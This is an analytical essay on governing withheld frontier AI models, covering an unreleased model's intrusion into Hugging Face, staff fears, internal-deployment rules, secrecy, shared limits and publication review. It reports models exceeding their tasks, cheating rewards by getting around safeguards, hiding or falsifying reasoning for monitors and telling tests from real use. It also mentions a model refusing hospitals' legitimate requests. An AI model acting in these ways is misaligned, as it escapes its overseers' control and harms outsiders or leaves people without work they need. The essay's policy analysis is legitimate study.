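Withholding this model did not protect Hugging Face, which had no chance to test or prepare for it. OpenAI's control over the model did not ensure close supervision either. It had seen in late May that models under test were reaching the internet, but it did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

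The incident is weaker evidence of what would happen after a public release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it normally uses in commercial products, whereas customers would have used the model with safeguards on, and far more often. In an invented example, one task in 1,000 ends in an intrusion without safeguards and one in 100,000 with them. A laboratory that runs 10,000 tasks without safeguards should then expect 10 intrusions, while customers who run 10 million tasks with them should expect 100. Release would also let people who want to do harm use the model.

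Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real rates. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, alleges that the intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if that count is right, we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the models attempted.

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model OpenAI blames for the breach. Any rule that applies only once a model is released would not cover this kind of harm.

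### A debate among the staff

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates. Some people want to reserve future frontier models for internal use only, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Some insiders think the technical problems can be fixed.

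The sources report that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safeguards. The sources also report that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

These are reasons to worry about internal use as well as release. A model that can mislead its monitors can do so while helping the company's own engineers. People who want to keep such models for internal use therefore need a further argument, perhaps that a company can watch its own staff's use more closely than the public's, or that safety researchers need the strongest models to find out how to control them. Both arguments are reasonable, but Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that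 even internal testing and use carry risks. A halt to training would prevent new risks of this kind, but it would also prevent whatever good the new models might have done, and it would not make existing models safer.

The report is hard to weigh because "many employees" could mean most of the staff or a worried minority, and nobody can question unnamed sources. But staff who own shares have little financial reason to invent a fear that could stop releases.

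OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

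Anthropic's statement is right, and it is a better answer than an assurance that the models are securely contained. It is also convenient for a company that sells access to models, and it does not show that releasing them would be safe.

### Different rules for research, internal use and release

A model kept "inside the laboratory" can be in research or in internal deployment, which are very different. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

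During research, OpenAI trains and tests models in isolated environments with no live internet access, because it cannot yet rely on alignment (a model doing what its developers intend) to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI also has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

When OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees use it for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. It also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public version has. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, publishes a system card, brings in outside testers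 for its most capable models and reviews the alerts from internal use.

A model in an isolated research system is probably much less dangerous to outsiders than the same model working on the company's own software. But research has dangers of its own, as 日本時事新聞 explains. The model has not finished its safety training, and researchers may run far more copies together than a customer would. OpenAI, for example, used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

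OpenAI had accepted part of this reasoning before the July intrusion. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". This rule helps only if the company recognises the danger in time, and OpenAI did not rate Astra Critical until September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, proposes more broadly that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, though OpenAI admits that it is still working towards that standard.

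These are sensible requirements. The main weakness is that OpenAI both writes them and judges whether it has met them.

### The case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in 2025 that training the most advanced AI in secret would be unsafe and unethical.

The safety argument against secrecy is that only a small staff can check whether the system does what they intend, and they may be in a hurry to beat a rival. Outside researchers who might have noticed a flaw never get to look for it. The ethical argument is that a few people decide for everyone else. They gain enormous power over others if the project succeeds, and if it fails, the rest of the world suffers from a risk it never knew about or accepted.

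Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their most relevant internal measurements and let employees talk about how the company uses its models. He also wants each company to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally.

One objection to disclosure is that it would speed up competitors. Kokotajlo used to worry about this, but he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out even if the American public does not. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

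The comparison is weaker for American companies, which probably spy on one another less well than the Soviet Union spied on America. A rival's published measurements and staff accounts could help them identify which line of research works and raise money for it, and access to the rival's model would let them train on its answers. Supporters of openness reply that if every company followed the same rule, the harm would depend on whether the leaders would have used a longer lead for safety. But even then, if the firms that guard their secrets best are also the most careful, publication would pass knowledge from careful firms to careless ones.

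The other objection is misuse. Researchers who test for dangers may need a version of the model with fewer refusals, and their requests can look just like those of someone who wants to cause harm. Supporters point out that 10,000 known people are much easier to watch than the general public, and that human reviewers could read perhaps 0.1% of the conversations. But if a malicious researcher had 20 dangerous conversations, the chance that a random sample of that size would include even one is about 2%. The scheme would also need careful vetting and automated monitors that pick out suspicious conversations for people to read.

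The Hugging Face intrusion strengthens Kokotajlo's safety argument, because a model harmed outsiders who could not examine it. The misuse objection is a good reason to be careful about giving thousands of people access. It is a weak objection to his other proposals, since a criminal could not use an incident report to break into a hospital.

### Telling outsiders about a model without releasing it

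A developer can therefore withhold a model and still tell people it exists, how it performs in tests, what employees use it for and what has gone wrong. Companies like Hugging Face could use this information to strengthen their defences before they encountered a similar model, whether through public release or in some other way. Rivals would learn something too, as they did from OpenAI's perplexity figures, so the competition objection still applies, though less strongly than to sharing the model.

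It is harder to know whether to believe what the company says. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its work from within. ITPro reports that they can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice.

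This is much more than outsiders usually see of an unreleased model, but less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

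The limits on publication matter more. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public has the least information about from other sources. thezvi also objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so outsiders still won't know how well the review before internal use works.

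Employees could fill some of this gap. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried staff, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Named employees who could speak without losing their jobs would be easier to question than two dozen anonymous ones.

A more demanding proposal would require any company that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies. The rivals' safety teams could then look for faults that the developer had missed, and the developer would gain less from racing to build a better research tool. But lagging companies would catch up faster, at least at first, and many more people could misuse or copy the model. This would lose much of the protection that withholding the model was supposed to provide.

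### When the evidence counts against internal use too

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model should ask separately whether to release the model and whether to let its own staff use it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Release brings 20 units of benefit and internal use brings 12. At first, misuse by outsiders would cause 4 units of harm after release. The model's own harmful actions would cause 4 units of harm after release and 3 in internal use. Each entry is the benefit minus these harms.

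| What the developer learns | Public release | Internal use only | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20 − 4 − 4 = 12 | 12 − 3 = 9 | Release |
| The model could help outsiders make a pathogen, which triples the cost of misuse | 20 − 12 − 4 = 4 | 12 − 3 = 9 | Internal use |
| The model often goes beyond its task, which makes its own actions five times as costly | 20 − 4 − 20 = −4 | 12 − 15 = −3 | Neither, until the developer has fixed the fault |

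A model's knowledge of pathogens is mainly a danger if the wrong people can ask for it, so in this example it counts against release but doesn't change the case for internal use. Evidence that a model ignores the limits set on it counts against both release and internal use. Skill at breaking into computers can also count against both, because an attacker could use it and so could a model that has escaped its test environment. The example leaves out theft, which would make every option worse, since even an unused model is worth stealing as long as the company keeps a copy.

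The developer can still study a faulty model in isolation, which may be the only way to learn how to fix it. But it should not treat ordinary internal use as the cautious choice simply because the public has no access. If OpenAI's employees had given GPT-6.1 Astra everyday work, they would have faced the same tendency to go beyond its task that led the company to shelve the model's release, and the model would have had access to the company's source code.

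## Should one laboratory, the field or the state decide?

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could not stop another company from releasing a model with the same fault. Several groups often reach the same result at about the same time, and once one publishes it, everyone has it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When each of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the one with the most favourable view of it decides for all of them, so the step is taken more often than it should be. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

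### Five laboratories and one decision

Suppose five laboratories discover a training method that would do more harm than good if it became public. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With twenty laboratories and the same error rate, that chance rises to 88%.

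Letting any one laboratory block publication creates the opposite problem. If the method is useful and each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, at least one will block it 41% of the time. The table compares these two rules with a majority vote.

| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful method | Chance of withholding a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
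| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one laboratory can block | 0.001% | 41% |

Since nobody can take back a published method, the laboratories might prefer to require four votes out of five before publishing. They would then publish a harmful method only about 0.05% of the time, but withhold a useful one about 8% of the time.

These figures depend on the laboratories making separate mistakes. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and every rule in the table would fail 10% of the time. Suppose instead that half of each laboratory's 10% comes from a shared fault and the rest from its own errors. A harmful method is then published 28% of the time if any one laboratory can publish, and about 5% of the time under a majority vote. The vote is still much better, but more voters would not help with the cases that all the laboratories get wrong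 together, though a better test might.

AI laboratories share a good deal of evidence, because they use many of the same benchmarks and sometimes the same outside testers. They also share incentives, so a vote among developers that sell hosted access would probably lean towards secrecy whatever the evidence.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg discuss several remedies, including having the laboratories talk before any of them acts, to pool their evidence as well as their votes. Talking is harder when the finding is dangerous, since every extra person who learns it could leak it, but the laboratories may be able to compare test results without sharing the method.

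A laboratory that cannot consult the others can still take their likely judgements into account. Its decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else has published, and the others may have held back because they judged the method harmful. Suppose the laboratory initially gives publication a 50% chance of being safe, and each of the five laboratories is right 90% of the time. Its own favourable judgement raises the probability to 90%. If the other four all judged the method harmful, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Careful bidders at an auction reason in a similar way, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. But the other laboratories' silence is evidence only if they have the method and have had time to judge it.

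Each laboratory could also agree to follow the group's view, or that of a body the group trusts, even when it disagrees. The programmer who rebuilt GPT-2 and kept his copy private did roughly this. Deference works badly when a dissenting laboratory has evidence the others lack, or when the others have an interest in hiding the result.

The unilateralist's curse is probably worst for open weights. Even if a dozen developers keep their models on their own servers, a single release of a similar model gives everyone a copy. Open-weight developers are only months behind the leaders, so one of them will often be able to decide whether to release such a model.

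### Researchers' own rules

A profession can turn this kind of deference into a norm. In 2021, the Partnership on AI recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers, that research leaders review those harms early and commend staff who point them out, and that conferences set up a separate review for risky work. These recommendations have no legal force, so their effect depends on whether researchers choose to follow them.

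*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution was an AI agent that attacks computer systems. The agents were usually meant to make up for a shortage of human security testers. In 31 of the papers (57%), the authors recognised that someone could misuse the agent. In 27, they published its source code or the prompts that direct it.

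Happe and Cito counted a countermeasure as concrete if a paper's authors had reported a vulnerability or a bypassed safeguard to the company concerned, restricted access to their work for security reasons, or given defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Only 8 papers (15%) reported any of these. Including general security advice raises the share to 33%. By contrast, 91% described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in isolation.

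Recognising the danger did not seem to make researchers hold back. Of the 31 papers that mentioned misuse, 19 came with code or prompts, compared with 8 of the 23 that did not mention it. These numbers are small, and authors who release their code may mention misuse because they expect more questions about it. In nine papers, the authors got round a model's safeguards, and none reported telling its developer.

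The audit covers what authors wrote, so some may have taken precautions without mentioning them. In 23 papers, they didn't say whether the code was available. Most of the agents automated known attacks, and only one paper reported a new vulnerability, so some releases may have added little risk. But readers usually can't tell whether the authors considered this, because authors weighed the harms against the benefits and explained their decision to go ahead in only four papers.

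Six security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers that do not meet their ethics requirements. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to describe how they have reduced possible harms or to list the ones that remain. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will be enough, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the danger without doing anything about it.

A conference also has no power over a paper that its authors post online themselves. Nineteen of the 54 papers came from a separate search for preprints, which researchers post without peer review. Thirteen of these 19 came with code or prompts, compared with 14 of the other 35 papers. The difference could be due to chance, but the 13 preprints show that a team can easily publish an attack agent without a conference's approval.

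### Limits that developers would share

Companies could instead agree to limit what they build. No one would then have to decide whether to release a model that was never trained. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability. It also proposed an international authority, similar to the agency that inspects nuclear sites, that could inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not have needed licences or audits.

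In autumn 2026, the heads of two leading companies took up the idea again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, though he expected that progress would still seem fast. The news agency ANI summarised his plan as outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that he also called on 30 November for laws requiring risk assessments and independent testing, and that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

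Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks pacing AI development makes more sense than pausing it completely, because society could speed up or slow down depending on how well it was coping. But he says nobody knows what pacing means or how to enforce it, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November, when he published OpenAI's perplexity figures. He suggested that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Free Press Journal reports that his example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

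The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for the limits, did not say where the first one should be or when it might take effect. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, adds that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

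Even a simple numerical limit would be hard to apply fairly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. A common limit could therefore stop an Anthropic model but let an equally good OpenAI model continue. A company could also move away from the limit by using longer tokens.

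Measuring perplexity per character would solve this problem, but Pachocki's unnamed "other measurements" would still have to cover improvements made after pretraining. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz was unsure that perplexity was the right metric for pacing, but thought it much better than computing power alone, because companies are getting more out of the same computing power.

Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes the statement's two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter AI becomes than people, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate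 adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

A better monitoring tool could justify passing such a threshold but not, by itself, lifting the limit on intelligence relative to people, because that limit is meant to hold even for a system that behaves well. Altman wrote that the limit could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow, and that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. No capability test can determine that. The post gives no number, and Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

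Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post for the AI Futures Project, objects to a related plan. Under this plan, a company that wants to deploy a model must convince outside auditors that the model is safe or halt development. Westover thinks this check may come too late. It would also do nothing about a thief who stole a new training method before the company had built anything dangerous with it. Since nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a highly capable model is safe, auditors under commercial pressure might approve weak cases.

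Pachocki's limit would restrict development, so it could take effect earlier than a check before deployment. But someone would have to set the limit low enough to leave a margin, without knowing which abilities will appear at which score. Westover's doubt about safety cases also applies to the thresholds in the Altman and Brockman post, because companies would have to persuade someone that their safeguards were adequate.

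A shared limit would solve the unilateralist's curse if every developer accepted it, because the most optimistic one could no longer go ahead alone. But if lifting the limit required every developer's agreement, one that had fallen behind could hold back the leaders while it caught up. If each developer could instead lift the limit for itself by judging its own safeguards, the most optimistic one would again go first.

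An independent body could avoid both problems, but none yet has the authority. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman tied the common limits to the White House Accord, a legally unenforceable agreement that six companies signed in September. OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. It paused training of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", and a company will be reluctant to pause repeatedly if its rivals do not.

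### Government review before publication

Limits on training would leave much research untouched. A new method can improve models without more computing power, and publishing it would help developers who had never accepted the limits. Scher (2026) therefore argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt to the most advanced AI would have to cover research as well as chips. Scher has helped draft an international agreement for such a halt. The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms governments could use to check that others were obeying a research ban, but leaves open which research they should ban.

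One way to enforce a ban on certain research is to review results before publication. Organisations whose work is close to the banned kind would submit their results to a verification authority, which would check them, perhaps with automated classifiers. By then the researchers have already done the work, and a group that wants to keep a banned discovery for itself would not submit it. Review would therefore mainly stop honest or careless researchers from giving a method to everyone else. Scher also suggests that researchers register their plans in advance. This could prevent accidental violations, though it is hard to predict what a line of research will lead to.

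Auditors inside companies would see more. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for the leading AI companies. An AI system could also review a company's code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not have to see trade secrets. The governments would then need to know that the system was competent and that nobody could trick it.

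These checks work only on organisations the authority knows about, and much research needs little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 processors provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and large experiments are easier to detect. A secret group might therefore discover a promising method but struggle to confirm that it works at scale.

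Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do most research without human experts. Scher would rely mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find them. The US financial regulator offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Capability tests could also help detect violations of an agreement that froze both computing power and methods. Models should largely stop improving under such an agreement, so an unexplained gain would suggest a violation. But researchers cannot yet accurately predict a model's capability from the resources used to build it, and models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. A gain may also come from a better test set-up, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on ARC-AGI-3.

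Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of companies break the rules, and that testers find an unexplained gain at 60% of these companies and at 15% of the others. About 17% of the companies with such a gain would then have broken the rules, as would about 2% of those without one. A 17% chance is a good reason to inspect a company's records, but it is far too low to justify a penalty. Scher likewise concludes that test results can prompt an investigation but cannot provide definitive evidence. The tests also require access to the model, so they cannot expose an entirely secret project.

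### Laws that already reach publication

Some existing laws restrict publication, though legislators did not write them with AI in mind. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret by default, so it could cover a test transcript in which a model worked out such a design. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government prohibit publishing patent applications that affect national security, but it does not apply to a company that describes its method in a paper without seeking a patent.

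In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on military and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to their control list. But the list generally leaves out software in the public domain, so a company may need a licence to send a program to one foreign customer but not to post it for the whole world.

Beyond such special cases, no general American or European law appears to require researchers to get permission before publishing an AI method or a model's weights. The European Union's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. American policy could change, because the Democrats made large gains in the November 2026 midterm elections and some lawmakers want tougher AI rules. But President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, according to The Straits Times.

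### What a publication law could damage

A law or treaty binds only the countries that adopt it. If developers elsewhere publish the same methods, the restriction prevents little misuse and stops scientists in the participating countries from discussing methods that are already public. The restriction would do more good if outsiders depended on the participants' research. Scher expects that if the leading groups published nothing and prevented leaks, others would have to rely on open research that might be several months behind. But an important method can be a small piece of knowledge that is hard to keep secret, so secrecy would probably only delay the other groups.

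The damage to science could extend well beyond the banned topics. In 2022, a reviewer would have had to decide whether reinforcement learning from human feedback was safety research or capability research, when it was both. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Fear of prosecution would probably also drive people away from permitted work that resembled the banned kind, including some work needed to make AI safe.

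Scher warns that governments could also use these powers for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. An official could block a paper that embarrasses the government by calling it dangerous. If the authority reads every report of a new way to break into computers first, intelligence agencies may ask it to delay publication so that they can use the method themselves.

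Large companies might capture the review process. They employ many of the people qualified to review this research, and they can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small laboratory. A reviewer who hopes to work for one of them has a reason to approve its papers and to be strict with its competitors.

A publication law could reduce these risks if it covered a narrow list of topics, gave authors reasons and a right of appeal, and made each ban temporary. American secrecy orders on patents, for example, normally last a year unless the government renews them. A similar limit for AI would also force officials to check regularly whether another developer had already published the same thing.

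## When should an earlier safety strategy be revised?

An expiry date makes officials review a restriction, but they still need to know what would justify changing it. That is easier to work out if we treat a safety strategy as a set of assumptions, a trigger and an action.

Suppose a developer plans to give its next model only to vetted defenders for six months (the action) if the model can break into well-protected networks (the trigger). It assumes that no open-weight model will match this ability within six months, that the defenders will repair most of the flaws they find, and that it can afford to wait. It might later have any of three grounds for revising the plan:

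- An assumption has proved false. Another company might publish the weights of an equally capable model after two months.
- The action no longer works. Criminals might be buying access from one of the vetted customers.
- The action has become more costly. A rival might be winning customers with a similar hosted model.

One event can give a developer more than one ground for revising its strategy. A rival's open-weight release disproves the assumption about substitutes and also takes away customers. The developer should still say which ground it relies on, because different grounds require different changes. If everyone can download a substitute, the developer may as well end the restriction. If criminals are gaining access through one customer, it should vet customers better.

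### Cost as a reason and as an excuse

Outsiders can often check whether a substitute exists or whether vetting has failed, but they can rarely check how much a rule burdens a company. A company should also expect the burden to grow when a safety rule starts to matter, since a rule that is never a burden probably never changes what the company does. A developer that drops its rules whenever they become burdensome has committed to following them only when doing so is easy.

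Under the decision rule used earlier, restriction has to be worth the benefit that people forgo, not the company's cost. That benefit may stay the same even if the company's losses triple.

A company can legitimately revise a safety rule because of cost if the original rule allowed for it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Suppose a company had promised to keep such monitoring as long as it added less than 30%. At 20% the company would have to continue, but at 40% it could revise the rule without breaking its promise. If it had set no limit, stopping at 20% would break the promise, even if it had a good reason.

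A rule's burden on the people it was meant to protect can also be a fair reason to revise it. If hospitals cannot repair their systems because a model refuses their requests, the developer should count that as part of the benefit lost, whether or not the rule included it.

### Commitment against flexibility

A safety commitment is valuable because it binds a company even when keeping it is difficult. Rivals, governments and employees can plan around it, and a company that knows it must have safeguards ready before a launch has a strong reason to build them. But people write such rules before they have seen the models the rules will govern, so they may choose a trigger that nobody can measure or require a safeguard that turns out to be useless.

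Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a rule when it starts to bind does society 10 units of good if the rule is right and 15 units of harm if it is wrong, and that abandoning it is worth nothing either way. A company free to revise the rule abandons it whenever it is wrong, but also in half the cases where it is right, because following it is expensive. Outside reviewers would abandon it in 80% of the cases where it is wrong and keep it in 90% of the cases where it is right.

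| Who can revise the rule | Average value if the rule is right 80% of the time | Average value if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.0 | 0 |
| The company | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Outside reviewers | 6.6 | 4.2 |

A rigid rule is better than one the company can change at will if the people who wrote it were well informed. If they weren't, letting even a self-interested company change it gives a better result. The reviewers do best in both columns only because the example assumes that they are competent and have no stake in the answer. Reviewers who approve whatever the company wants would lower the result to that of the second row.

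One compromise is to allow revision only under conditions written in advance, with a published reason, after outside review, and with the same standard for loosening as for tightening. None of these requirements is enough alone. Nobody can list every relevant event in advance, so some revisions will have to respond to events the conditions do not cover. A company can publish a respectable reason for a decision it made on other grounds, and outside reviewers may depend on the company for access.

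Loosening a safety rule should require the same standard of evidence as tightening one. A company that weakens a rule because it predicts that rivals will be careless should also be willing to strengthen one because it predicts a danger. The same standard should not apply to speed, because a company can reasonably tighten a rule quickly and take longer over a release it can't undo.

### The bird flu papers

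A well-known reversal in biology shows how hard it can be to separate new evidence from pressure. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it announced its unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the work.

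On 30 March 2012 the board changed its mind and voted unanimously in favour of publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 in favour of communicating Fouchier's results after further revision.

Several developments after the first vote concerned the assumptions behind it. Both teams revised their papers, and Fouchier made clear that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The board heard confidential briefings about the risks and benefits. It also cited new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature.

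The government had also not found a workable way to give the redacted details to the scientists and health officials who needed them, as the plan to redact the papers required. If nobody received the details, redaction would weaken surveillance much more than the board had expected.

The board was also under pressure. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu researchers, had favoured full publication after a delay. Michael Osterholm, a board member, later complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that officials had designed the March meeting's agenda to produce its result.

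The split vote suggests that the board did more than give in to pressure. It faced much the same pressure over both papers, yet six members objected to Fouchier's and none to Kawaoka's, so members were probably responding to differences between the two. But Osterholm's complaint is serious even if the decision was right. A board that hears mainly from people who want to publish may get accurate facts and still miss the best case against publication, so someone should have been assigned to present that case.

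### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, adopted a broader restriction in 2018. Nate Soares, its executive director at the time, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

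Fear of helping others build more capable AI was only one of his reasons. He also thought that researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to explain half-finished ideas to outsiders. They would think more freely, he believed, if they could share an idea with colleagues before worrying about its dangers. He acknowledged that the policy might disappoint people who wanted to follow the work.

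The strategy therefore depended on private research soon producing important insights. In December 2020, MIRI reported that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to focus mainly on them. In late 2021, it published long discussions between its researchers and people who disagreed with them. By January 2024, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and the public reaction to AI in 2023 had made them more hopeful about persuading people.

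MIRI had good grounds for the change, since a central assumption had proved false. But that does not show whether publishing the private research would have been safe or dangerous. The programme failed for other reasons, and an organisation that wants to persuade the public has to speak openly, whatever it thinks about information hazards.

Secrecy also kept outsiders from examining MIRI's private work, so they could not tell MIRI that a line of research looked unpromising, and donors had to rely on its leaders' judgement. This drawback is easy to miss when a strategy is new. MIRI did eventually report the failure candidly. If it had set a date for a few trusted outsiders to review the private work, they might have found the problem sooner, and the review would have revealed little to anyone else.

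### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a capability area it tracks if another developer produces or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done.

The clause also requires OpenAI to judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to acknowledge the change publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

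The clause makes sense if most people who would misuse OpenAI's system would find the rival's an adequate substitute. Strict safeguards on OpenAI's model would then prevent little harm while still inconveniencing legitimate users. Writing such a clause in advance is also much better than inventing it on the day a rival launches.

But the clause applies even if the rival has only developed the system and not released it. The public cannot use an unreleased system as a substitute, so the rival's progress alone is a poor reason for OpenAI to relax its safeguards for the public. OpenAI could refuse to use the clause then, because relaxing them would increase the risk, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

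The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 51% and still meet the requirement. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent such a large reduction, and a series of small reductions could each seem harmless while the total risk grew. The clause also doesn't oblige OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves, so it makes safeguards easier to loosen than to tighten.

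A better clause would require an outside body to confirm that the rival's model is a substitute. It would also restore the old safeguards automatically after a few months unless that body agreed to extend the change.

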